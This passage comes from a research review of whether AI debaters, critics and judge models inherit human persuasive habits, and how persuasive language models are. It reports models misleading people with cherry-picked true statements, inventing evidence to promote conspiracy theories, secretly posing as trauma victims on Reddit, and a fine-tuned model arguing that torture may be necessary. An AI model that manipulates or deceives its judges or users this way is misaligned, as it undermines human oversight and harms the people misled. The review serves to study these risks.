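The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.67. A model that wrote "clearly" only one time in ten would better reflect its own ignorance, but its loss would be 1.42, and training would push the rate back towards 60%. Readers could infer from a reviewer's "clearly" that somebody had checked, but they can't infer that from the model's.

Experiments on factual questions show something similar. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested models on questions they had to answer from memory, varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. The models learned these examples more slowly than familiar ones, and as they learned them, their false answers to other questions increased linearly.

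Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If the answers in those examples are "I don't know", the model learns to give that answer too. Confident guessing is therefore avoidable. But people trying to win an argument seldom write "I don't know", so a model that imitates them would see few examples of it.

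A competing explanation is that fine-tuning damages the model's existing knowledge. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models began making confident false predictions as they began learning about new individuals, and they quickly got worse on those they had learned about in pretraining. Mixing old facts into the new data only partly helped. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also attributes the false answers to lost knowledge. When the model had to learn a task but no new facts, freezing some of its parameters reduced the errors while maintaining performance on the task.

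The two explanations have different consequences for oversight models. Freezing parameters may protect a model's knowledge, but a confident tone would probably remain if it is part of the task, as it is in debate. None of these experiments measured tone or persuasion, so they are only indirect evidence for the mechanism.

The mechanism should also matter less when the model can see what the human writer saw. Arnesen and colleagues let their debaters read the whole story. Someone reviewing a scientific paper, by contrast, may write that an idea isn't new because they remember reading it elsewhere. A model that imitates the review can see the paper but may not know the earlier work.

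### Style comes more easily than skill

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on ChatGPT's output. The models picked up its style and persona and followed instructions better, but they improved much less in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers still had trouble telling them from ChatGPT. The training text came from a model instead of from people, but the imitation loss works the same way on both.

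A model trained to imitate human debaters may pick up their habits more easily than their reasoning, partly because the habits are repeated more often. If people overstate their evidence in three speeches out of ten, the 564 human speeches that Arnesen and colleagues used would contain about 170 examples of the habit, spread over many stories. The reason a passage supports an answer appears only in the speeches about that story. Learning how debaters sound can therefore lower the model's loss on nearly every example, while learning how to weigh one passage helps with very few.

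The 2023 finding doesn't hold for every kind of imitation. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that had become much better at mathematics by imitating hundreds of thousands of examples from its larger R1 model, most of them worked solutions. These solutions include the intermediate steps, so a model can copy more of the skill from the text. Human arguments that show how the writer checked a claim might also pass on some of the skill of checking, but a debate speech usually presents a conclusion and the evidence for it without showing how the speaker found them.

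### The "Emergent Persuasion" experiment

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether imitation passes on a habit of persuading. It examined whether a model would start trying to persuade people without being told to. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for three passes through a set of persuasive arguments on harmless topics. Each training example had a claim as the user's message and an argument for that claim as the reply.

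For the test they adapted a benchmark of 600 claims called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. A simulated user says that they don't believe a claim, the model replies, and another model decides whether the reply tries to bring the user round. The original benchmark instructs the model to persuade, and Chang and colleagues removed that instruction. These are the shares of first replies that contained an attempt:

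| Kind of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

Attempts to persuade also rose on harmless factual claims, where the original model already made them 91% of the time. That figure reflects how broad the measure is, since persuading someone who doubts a true statement often just means correcting them.

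The change on conspiracy theories is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the change on plainly harmful claims is much weaker evidence. If the 600 claims divide evenly among the six categories, 4% means four claims, and a difference between zero and four in a hundred would arise by chance about one time in eight. Still, one of the four or so replies is disturbing. When a user says that kidnapping and torturing an innocent person is wrong, the original model agrees, but the fine-tuned model calls this view "deeply troubling" and suggests that such measures may sometimes be necessary to protect others.

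The score on controversial claims may not have changed because the benchmark counts only attempts to persuade the user towards the listed claim. The original model tended to present several points of view, while the fine-tuned one often took a definite stand for or against the claim. Since arguments against the claim didn't count, fine-tuning could have made the model more one-sided on these topics without raising its score.

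#### Who wrote the training arguments

The arguments came from a set that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 for its own research on persuasion, and people wrote only a small part of it. Anthropic chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed opinions, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. It asked three people to defend each of the 56 claims in about 250 words and promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. This produced about 168 human arguments. Five Claude models wrote nearly all the rest, following four different prompts.

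One of the prompts allowed the models to make up facts and sources. Chang and colleagues removed the 280 deceptive arguments from the set of 1,294 because they wanted to see what honest persuasion would teach. People had written 168 of the remaining 1,014, or about one in six. The experiment therefore mostly shows what happens when one model imitates other models' persuasive writing. Claude models learned from human text too, but we can't infer from that whether the 168 human arguments alone would have had the same effect.

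The number 280 is also exactly one argument from each of five models for each of the 56 claims. The researchers seem to have removed arguments based on the prompt and left in any false statements that the human writers may have made while competing for a bonus.

#### What the model may have learned

The training set contains arguments for both claims on every topic, so the side a reply took can't have depended on which claim was true. The simplest pattern a model could learn from this is to argue for whatever claim the user mentions. A model that had learned only this would defend a conspiracy theory when a user rejects it, without having become more deceptive or more skilful. It would have copied the advocate's role along with the argument, but Chang and colleagues didn't test for this.

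The researchers also tested whether they could get the same result without changing the model's weights. They used a technique called steering, which adds signals to the model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as being evil or sycophantic. The steered models showed the traits but didn't reliably try to persuade more often, and even a signal built from examples of persuasive replies had little effect. Fine-tuning on replies from a stereotypically evil character had a much larger effect, raising persuasion attempts from 0% to 82% on plainly harmful claims and lowering them from 91% to 6% on harmless facts. The kind of text a model imitates therefore clearly matters, although this text also came from a model.

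The study did not test the same model fine-tuned on neutral explanations of the same 56 claims. That comparison would help a great deal, because any further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, and this could account for some of the increase. Chang and colleagues used one small model, one persuasive data set and one random seed, and they relied on a model to judge what counts as an attempt. They also measured attempts, not success, and a reply can count as an attempt without changing anyone's mind, overstating anything or omitting anything.

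### Critics that learn from human critiques

Critics show more clearly what human text passes on, because people wrote more of their training material. They also show that much of it is useful. When human raters looked for flaws in summaries, the critic that Saunders and colleagues trained on human critiques helped them find about 50% more. Raters with the critic's help were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that people had written to mislead. In one example from their data, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. A rater can check a comment like that against the story in seconds.

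However, the task also taught the critic a bad habit, because the researchers made it produce a criticism every time, even when the answer was perfect. A separate score, the model's estimate of the probability that the answer had any flaw, could be used to decide whether to ask for a criticism. Without that score, a good summary would get whatever objection most resembles the ones people make, which comes close to an appeal to plausibility. The number of flaws that raters found doesn't measure how often such an objection misled them.

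Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with recognition as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. A model's written critique may therefore not reflect why it rated an answer as flawed.

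More recent work on judge models suggests that imitating human critiques only sometimes improves judgment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, fine-tuned two models on human critiques from a set of 12,000 examples. The models had to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for Gemma3-12B but fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. On new examples from the same collection as the critiques, the smaller model's accuracy stayed about level, at 72.2%. Its largest drop was on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, from 52.3% to 46.2%. One would expect these results if the smaller model had learned how critiques in that collection sound but little about how to assess other answers.

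Li and colleagues did much better when they used the critiques as a source of points to check. Their system learned to list what a good critique of a pair of answers should mention, and rewarded the judge for choosing the right answer and covering those points correctly. Accuracy rose to 69.2% for the smaller model and 70.3% for the larger. Part of the gain comes from extra data, because this method also used 48,000 further examples that had verdicts but no critiques. But rewarding only correct verdicts, on the full set of examples, brought the smaller model to just 65.9%.

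A judge that chooses between two answers will often be right by luck, so a correct verdict can also come with a bad explanation. Without the reward for covering the right points, about 26% of the larger judge's correct verdicts came with a critique whose main argument mostly disagreed with the human one, compared with 17% with the reward.

### What models pick up from peer reviews

Scientific reviewers have no assigned side, but they have habits. Conferences publish very large numbers of their reviews, and researchers fine-tune models on them partly to copy those habits. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim as capturing both the style and the critical nature of peer review.

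Idahl and Ahmadi (2024), in *OpenReviewer*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 79,000 reviews from two leading machine learning conferences, then had it review 400 new papers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave an average score of 8.1 out of 10, high enough to accept most of them. GPT-4o, which hadn't had this training, gave 7.7. After fine-tuning, the model gave 5.4, the same as the human reviewers, so it had learned to score about as severely on average as they did.

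It is less clear that the model learned the reviewers' judgment. Its scores differed from the mean human score for the same paper by 0.96 points on average. The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, and if they follow a bell curve, a program that gave every paper 5.4 would also be off by about $0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.96$. The average error is therefore consistent with a model that learned how harsh reviewers are in general but not which papers deserve low scores. GPT-4o's comparisons of reviews of the same paper suggest that the model learned more than this. GPT-4o rated the fine-tuned model's review closer to the human ones 60% to 76% of the time, depending on which other model had written the alternative. But this measures resemblance to human reviews, and Idahl and Ahmadi acknowledge that resemblance isn't always a sign of quality.

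OpenReviewer was also trained only on reviews whose writers rated themselves fairly confident. This is a reasonable way to select for expertise, but it also selects for the way confident people write. A model that imitates those reviews learns to sound confident whether or not it has the expertise. Nobody has checked whether OpenReviewer states its criticisms with more certainty than a model trained on all the reviews would, although the discarded reviews would make this easy to test.

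Raw reviews can also teach a model to be vague. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, trained one model on reviewers' comments as written and another on comments that GPT-5.4 had rewritten with the help of the authors' replies. The rewritten comments were more specific about what was wrong and how to fix it. On a measure of specificity, the first model's criticisms scored 0.27 and the second's 0.96, though the first model shared slightly more wording with the reference criticisms. The comparison somewhat favours the second model because the references had been rewritten in a similar way, but the large gap suggests that a model can easily learn reviewers' phrasing without the particulars that make a criticism checkable. Ma and colleagues report that even the second model could still write fluent but generic comments until they added reward training.

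Ma and colleagues' data had the same gap as the task that Saunders and colleagues set. It contained only faults that reviewers had raised, so the model never saw a case in which the right response was to report no fault. After reward training, Ma and colleagues asked the final model to look for 360 specific faults that the papers didn't have. It correctly declined 78% of the time and claimed to find the fault in the other 22%. False alarms at that rate are a serious problem for someone who relies on a critic, particularly if they read like a real reviewer's comments.

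#### Copies of copies

Reviews that people submit today may contain text generated by a model. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects models trained on those reviews. They first trained a reviewer model on conference reviews from 2018 to 2023, most of which predate the wide use of ChatGPT for reviewing. They then trained two versions of it further on 2024 reviews, one on official reviews and the other on reviews generated by the first model.

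The version trained on model-written reviews was less severe than the one trained on official reviews. It gave a 3 to 11% of papers, compared with 20%, and gave more papers a 6. Its reviews of the same paper also resembled each other more. So imitation doesn't preserve all habits equally. When a model learns from another model's output, rare judgments start to disappear as common ones become more frequent.

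In the pair of reviews that Ho and colleagues print as an illustration, the review from the second version describes the results as "not convincing enough" three times and barely explains why. The review from the version trained on official reviews is better, but it also criticizes the paper for lacking a detailed discussion of its limitations and possible applications. A reviewer could say this about almost any paper, often correctly, which makes the criticism plausible but uninformative. One pair of reviews can't show how common such comments are, or whether human reviewers make them just as often.

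The result bears on debate training as well, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the speeches that Arnesen and colleagues' debaters imitated.

### What later training adds to human style

AI assistants start as base models, which have only been through pretraining. They then go through instruction tuning, which usually means imitating good answers, followed by reward training. A habit that comes from human text in general should already appear in the base model. If a habit appears only in the finished assistant, later training must have added or strengthened it.

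In general writing style, base models are closer to humans than instruction-tuned models are. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words of a human text, asked for the next 500, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. They used thousands of texts, from fiction to academic papers, and counted 66 features of grammar and style. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used these features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o wrote in a dense style full of nouns, and used phrases like "leaning on his agility" two to five times as often as people did. A simple classifier could tell a base model's text from a human's about 75% of the time, and the other models' text from a human's more than 90% of the time.

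*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to the stylistic range of human writing. Arguments change in a similar way when assistants help write them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model contained half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, which the researchers take as a sign that arguments from personal experience had disappeared. Models that revised human drafts used 57% to 90% more adjectives, and at least 40% more even when asked for minimal edits. Appeals to personal experience are among the most common moves in human argument, and finished assistants seem to use them less, so they don't simply inherit people's habits of argument.

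These are differences in grammar and vocabulary, and a debater can cherry-pick in any style. Studies of confidence are more relevant. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from three families on three reasoning tests. Instruction tuning made the models more confident without making them correspondingly more accurate. If a model becomes more confident but is right no more often, a judge can rely less on its confidence, as with the overconfident financial adviser.

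*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how confident a model sounds with the probability it gives to its own answer. In base models the two had a weak positive relation. Instruction-tuned models generally sounded more confident, but there was almost no relation between the two measures (a correlation of −0.005, averaged over tasks and prompts). The researchers don't conclude that base models are reliable, and the weak relation in those models would help a judge only slightly more than the near-zero one in instruction-tuned models.

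Counts of expressions like "certainly" and "perhaps" are harder to interpret. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that base models used far fewer of them than instruction-tuned models when answering short questions. The count includes expressions of both certainty and doubt, so a higher number could mean more bluster or more caution.

Overall, confident framing in a finished assistant seems to be added to or amplified by later training more than copied directly from how people write. People may still be the cause, because the raters whose preferences guide reward training tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty. Their preference for confidence can reach the model through their ratings even if they hedge often in their own writing. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate this effect from that of imitating example answers,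 because reward training and imitation both take place after the base model is trained.

The starting model therefore matters as well as the argument data. An oversight model that starts as an assistant may be overconfident before it sees its first debate speech. Fine-tuning on human text could then make this worse or better. Such fine-tuning made Llama a far more critical reviewer.

### Evidence against inheritance, and the missing experiment

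Training a model to imitate persuasive text doesn't always make it more persuasive. In one very large experiment on political opinions, models trained to imitate successful persuasive dialogues changed people's minds about as much as models that weren't. This suggests that a model may already be able to use the moves in such dialogues, or may copy their surface features without what made them persuasive. The models could still have picked up tricks, because using more of them may not make a model more persuasive if they replace better arguments.

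Researchers have also found that fine-tuning on sound human arguments can reduce the share of fallacies in what a model writes. This is evidence that training on human arguments doesn't always corrupt a model. It also fits the account of imitation given here, since a model that imitates careful examples should become more careful.

Nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models on human arguments with and without the tricks, then counted the tricks in what the models write. In such an experiment, one model would imitate the original speeches from the New York University debates, and a second would imitate the same speeches after an editor had toned down the overstatements and put back the decisive passages that speakers had left out. A third would imitate neutral summaries of the same stories, to show how much of any change comes from fine-tuning of any kind. All three should start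 from a base model, so that habits from instruction tuning don't hide the effect, and none should be rewarded for winning.

Readers who know the stories would then mark each overstatement, omission and unsupported explanation without knowing which model wrote the speech. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overstated speeches from 30% to 40%, the researchers would need about 350 speeches from each model. Judges who haven't read the stories could give verdicts on the same speeches, half of which would argue for wrong answers. Their verdicts would show whether the moves passed on to the model also mislead judges.

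## How persuasive are language models, and do they persuade the way people do?

In text conversations, the strongest language models now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. Much of their advantage seems to come from making more factual claims than a person has time to type. They can also lead people to false answers about as easily as to true ones, at least when people have no way to check. These studies can't show whether models learned a habit from human arguments, but one compared training by imitation with training by reward, and others compared the persuasion techniques that people and models use.

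### Imitation compared with reward

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In most conversations, one of 19 models tried to persuade a participant to accept a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average and were 40% to 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

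The second experiment tested two ways of making Meta's Llama 3.1 models more persuasive. In the imitation method, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the reward method, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. On every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This is reward training in the broad sense, because a score selected the replies, but it did not change the weights of the model that wrote them.

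| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Given the margin of error, imitation could have made the models anywhere from slightly less persuasive to about 0.7 points more persuasive, so it clearly helped less than reward did. Selecting replies raised the smallest Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

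Copying persuasive conversations made the models more accurate, possibly because many of the conversations were by GPT-4o, which made fewer false claims than the small Llama model did. The Llama models may have copied GPT-4o's more careful claims along with its manner.

The result is only indirect evidence about inheritance, because models wrote the persuasive side of every conversation. Some conversations were probably selected for a large change of opinion that happened because the participant was easy to persuade, and those would have contained little worth copying. Human debate speeches might teach a model more or less than these conversations did.

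Other kinds of post-training also had a large effect. Two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, whereas a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. The more persuasive release was also less accurate, with a share of accurate claims 12.5 points lower.

### More claims, and more false ones

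The 2025 experiments also randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The most effective prompt, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that people use in politics did worse than the plain instruction: presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Tailoring the argument to information about the participant added less than half a point.

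Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the increase. But the same pattern appeared when they varied the model and the training, and information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between all the conditions.

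About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to reduce their accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

The false claims may not have persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims also had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A simpler explanation is that a model trained or prompted to keep producing facts runs short of true ones. If so, training an oversight model only to be persuasive could make it less truthful, even if the developer never directly rewarded false claims.

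### Against champion debaters and fundraisers

A year later, some of the same researchers compared models with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. They could win bonuses of £1,000, and many researched their issues in advance. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

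The models shifted opinion on British policy questions by about 14 points. The elite debaters fell 6 points short of that. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the model that had beaten them, review their results and see what it would have written at key moments. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Debaters drew level only with models that had to write as slowly and briefly as people do:

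| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Persuasion compared with unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Models held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted models | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of the argument's strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while ratings of how well the partner understood them fell by only about 7 points. This suggests that the restriction mainly made the models less informative rather than less warm. Because it changed both speed and length, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

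Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point a listener cares about, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Only the third is clearly a persuasion trick. The other two could describe a judge who learns from evidence, if the claims are true and the persuader hasn't picked only those that favor one side.

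The participants, though, were very poor at telling which claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones.

The advantage extended to what people did with small sums of money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to a model or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The model gave concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence.

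### A human tactic at a larger scale

People have long tried to win arguments by making more claims than anyone can answer. Some American competitive debaters read their evidence extremely fast so that opponents must leave points unanswered, which they call spreading. Critics of creationism named a similar tactic the Gish gallop, after the creationist debater Duane Gish. Web text and debate transcripts contain both the tactic and complaints about it, so a model trained on either could have inherited the idea.

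Human arguments are a less likely source of the messages' length. In these conversations even world-class debaters wrote only about 54 words at a time, and a model that imitated them would do the same. The long messages seem to have come mainly from the models' instructions and speed. In the 2026 experiments on opinions, every model was told to persuade by providing information and could produce hundreds of words in less than a second. So a developer who removed every Gish gallop from the training data might still end up with a model that overwhelms its judge.

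Length limits deal with the problem more directly. The New York University debates allowed 750 characters per turn, or about 125 words, which is less than half the average message from an unrestricted model. A critic that lists faults in someone's code has no such limit unless its developers set one. A length limit doesn't prevent cherry-picking, though, and a debater with less space has more reason to choose only favourable evidence.

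### The techniques that people and models use

In 2024 Carlos Carrasco-Farré compared arguments written by people with about equally persuasive arguments written by language models. The models' arguments had more complex grammar and used more moral language. This was early evidence that models could be as persuasive as people while using somewhat different means.

Newer work finds larger differences. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations in which five models answered everyday questions taken from Reddit, on subjects from marketing to mental health. They compared the models' replies with the most popular human comments on the same posts. These are some of the differences between replies from models with no instruction to persuade and the human comments:

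- Models appealed to logic in 68.9% of replies, and people in 22.6%.
- Framing, which means presenting facts from a chosen angle, appeared in 34.3% of the models' replies and about 5% of the human ones.
- People appealed to negative emotions more often, by about 10 percentage points, and to the experience of ordinary people more often, by about 8.
- Only people used threats.

The models still used 26 of the 27 techniques that appeared in the human comments. This is only weak evidence that they learned their techniques from people, because the labels came from a fixed list of 40 techniques and would have missed any others. The proportions are more informative, because a model that imitated these comments perfectly would use each technique about as often as the people did, and none of the five models came close.

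Some of the gap may be an artefact of the method. A long reply has room for more techniques than a short comment, and "logical appeal" is so broad a label that it could apply to any reply that gives reasons. Another model did most of the labelling, and two human experts who labelled a sample of the models' replies agreed much less on some techniques than on others. Like the fallacy collections, the labels also can't separate a fair argument from a misleading one.

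*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that essays written with heavy help from a model cited statistics and expert opinion more often than essays people wrote alone. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, human persuaders said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening more than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which people relied mainly on information.

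The evidence on confident framing is less consistent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people and models try to steer quiz participants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did, and participants were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that their models used such words less often than people did, and that differences in wording didn't explain the models' advantage. The two studies used different models and tasks, so heavy use of extreme words may be particular to some models.

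Both studies found that models hedged less than people. A reply without "maybe" or "in my opinion" can sound certain even if it contains no emphatic words. Neither study found that hedging less made the models more persuasive, but a judge who wants to know how strong the evidence is would still lack the information that hedges can give.

### Does truth have an advantage?

A very persuasive adviser would be less worrying if people could generally tell a good case from a bad one. The quiz by Liu and colleagues is a useful test of this because it resembles consultancy. Participants chose between two answers to each question while chatting with a persuader, who argued for the right answer about half the time. The quiz included trivia questions, forecasting questions and questions designed to invite a mistake. Participants earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when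 participants chose the answer they argued for. The researchers warned participants that the advice might not be helpful.

Participants who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. If each persuader argued for the right answer half the time, average accuracy would be about 68.8% with Claude and 70.2% with a person. Advice would then not help participants on average, and Claude, the more persuasive of the two, might leave them slightly worse off.

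People followed honest advice much more often than dishonest advice, but most of them would have chosen the right answer anyway, so this doesn't show that they could judge the arguments. Compared with people working alone, Claude reduced accuracy slightly more when it argued for wrong answers than it increased accuracy when it argued for right ones. Its advantage over human persuaders was also larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points). Some of that difference is probably a ceiling effect, since people who argued for the right answer already succeeded about 85% of the time.

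Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Participants who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it became less willing to follow Claude later.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. A comparable group had answered the questions correctly only 47% of the time. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, they followed it 38% of the time if it had always been right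 and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong.

In those experiments, truth helped only if participants started out very confident in their own answer, and a judge who needs an oversight model usually lacks that confidence. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. Flattery is unrelated to whether an answer is right, and a system that checks only the factual claims in a message would miss it.

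#### Misleading people with true statements

The strongest recent evidence comes from a study of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in a separate check.

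Participants' belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when an ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted it, and fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against it. The one-point difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. A version with its safety training removed gave similar results. Participants thought the model gave stronger arguments and more new information when it promoted the theory, perhaps because they already found the theory partly credible.

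However, the two kinds of conversation differed in some of their effects. In the experiment with the unrestricted version, arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promoting one moved only 7% that far. People were also much more willing to change what they would post on social media after hearing a theory debunked than after hearing it promoted. They seem to have been more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. A judge who has to defend a verdict publicly might be more careful too, although the experiment didn't test that.

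A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the share of plainly false claims in conversations that promoted a theory from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief fell to 4.6 points. Arguing against theories worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the ordinary model's.

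Costello and colleagues describe what remained as paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The model picked out suggestive facts, omitted their context or placed them side by side so that they implied something false. Neither checking each sentence nor requiring genuine quotations would catch this cherry-picking.

Models varied widely in how willing they were to mislead. In a final experiment, the prompt allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as asked and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince. Here too, persuading people didn't depend on telling them as many falsehoods as possible, since Claude raised belief more than Gemini did even though 41% of its claims were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

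Developers can therefore train a model to resist requests to mislead. But a debater assigned a wrong answer has to argue for it, and a model like GPT-5.2 might refuse.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies that compared models with people and found an average difference in persuasiveness of only 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that the meta-analysis pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 with widely varying results. Differences in model, topic and format (a conversation or a single message) accounted for most of the variation. Newer models in live conversation would probably do better than that average.

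Format may also affect how persuasive a model is. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 formal debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters judged the model the winner in 51.2% of them, and it ranked sixth of 21 by average score. That is a strong result but far from superhuman. Formal debates resemble oversight debates more than political chats do.

Tadepalli accepts that models win in experiments but finds no evidence of comparable effects in the real world. His main explanation is that a model can argue well but can't make anyone listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects the ability to be hard to turn into influence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places current models between an average person and an average professional persuader at persuasion in a broad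 sense. He gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, and notes that winning a few pence from a £1 bonus is weak evidence about larger donations.

The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) supports the sceptics. Participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on a universal basic income, and after eight weeks their opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about ten times as much. Effects also faded in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. When participants were surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

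In one case outside the laboratory, however, a model did use personal testimony, which people use more than models do in ordinary replies. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts with GPT-4o on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users, and that some of them posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The model made this testimony up. The forum's users had asked others to challenge them, so they were already willing to read a long argument.

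A judge is in much the same position. The judge's job is to read the arguments, so nobody has to get the judge's attention first. The judge reads them as text, often lacks the knowledge to check them, and gives a verdict straight afterwards, before their effect can fade. A developer may then use the verdict to train another model, so the verdict can do harm even if the judge later doubts it. The laboratory results are therefore probably better evidence about oversight than about elections.

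We can't tell from a 10-point shift in someone's political opinion how often a judge would pick the wrong answer, and a judge in a debate also hears from an opponent. The quiz experiments are a better guide, since participants judged questions with known answers, knew that the advice might be bad and, in the study by Liu and colleagues, earned money for being right. Claude still led them to the wrong answer nearly half the time when it tried to mislead them.

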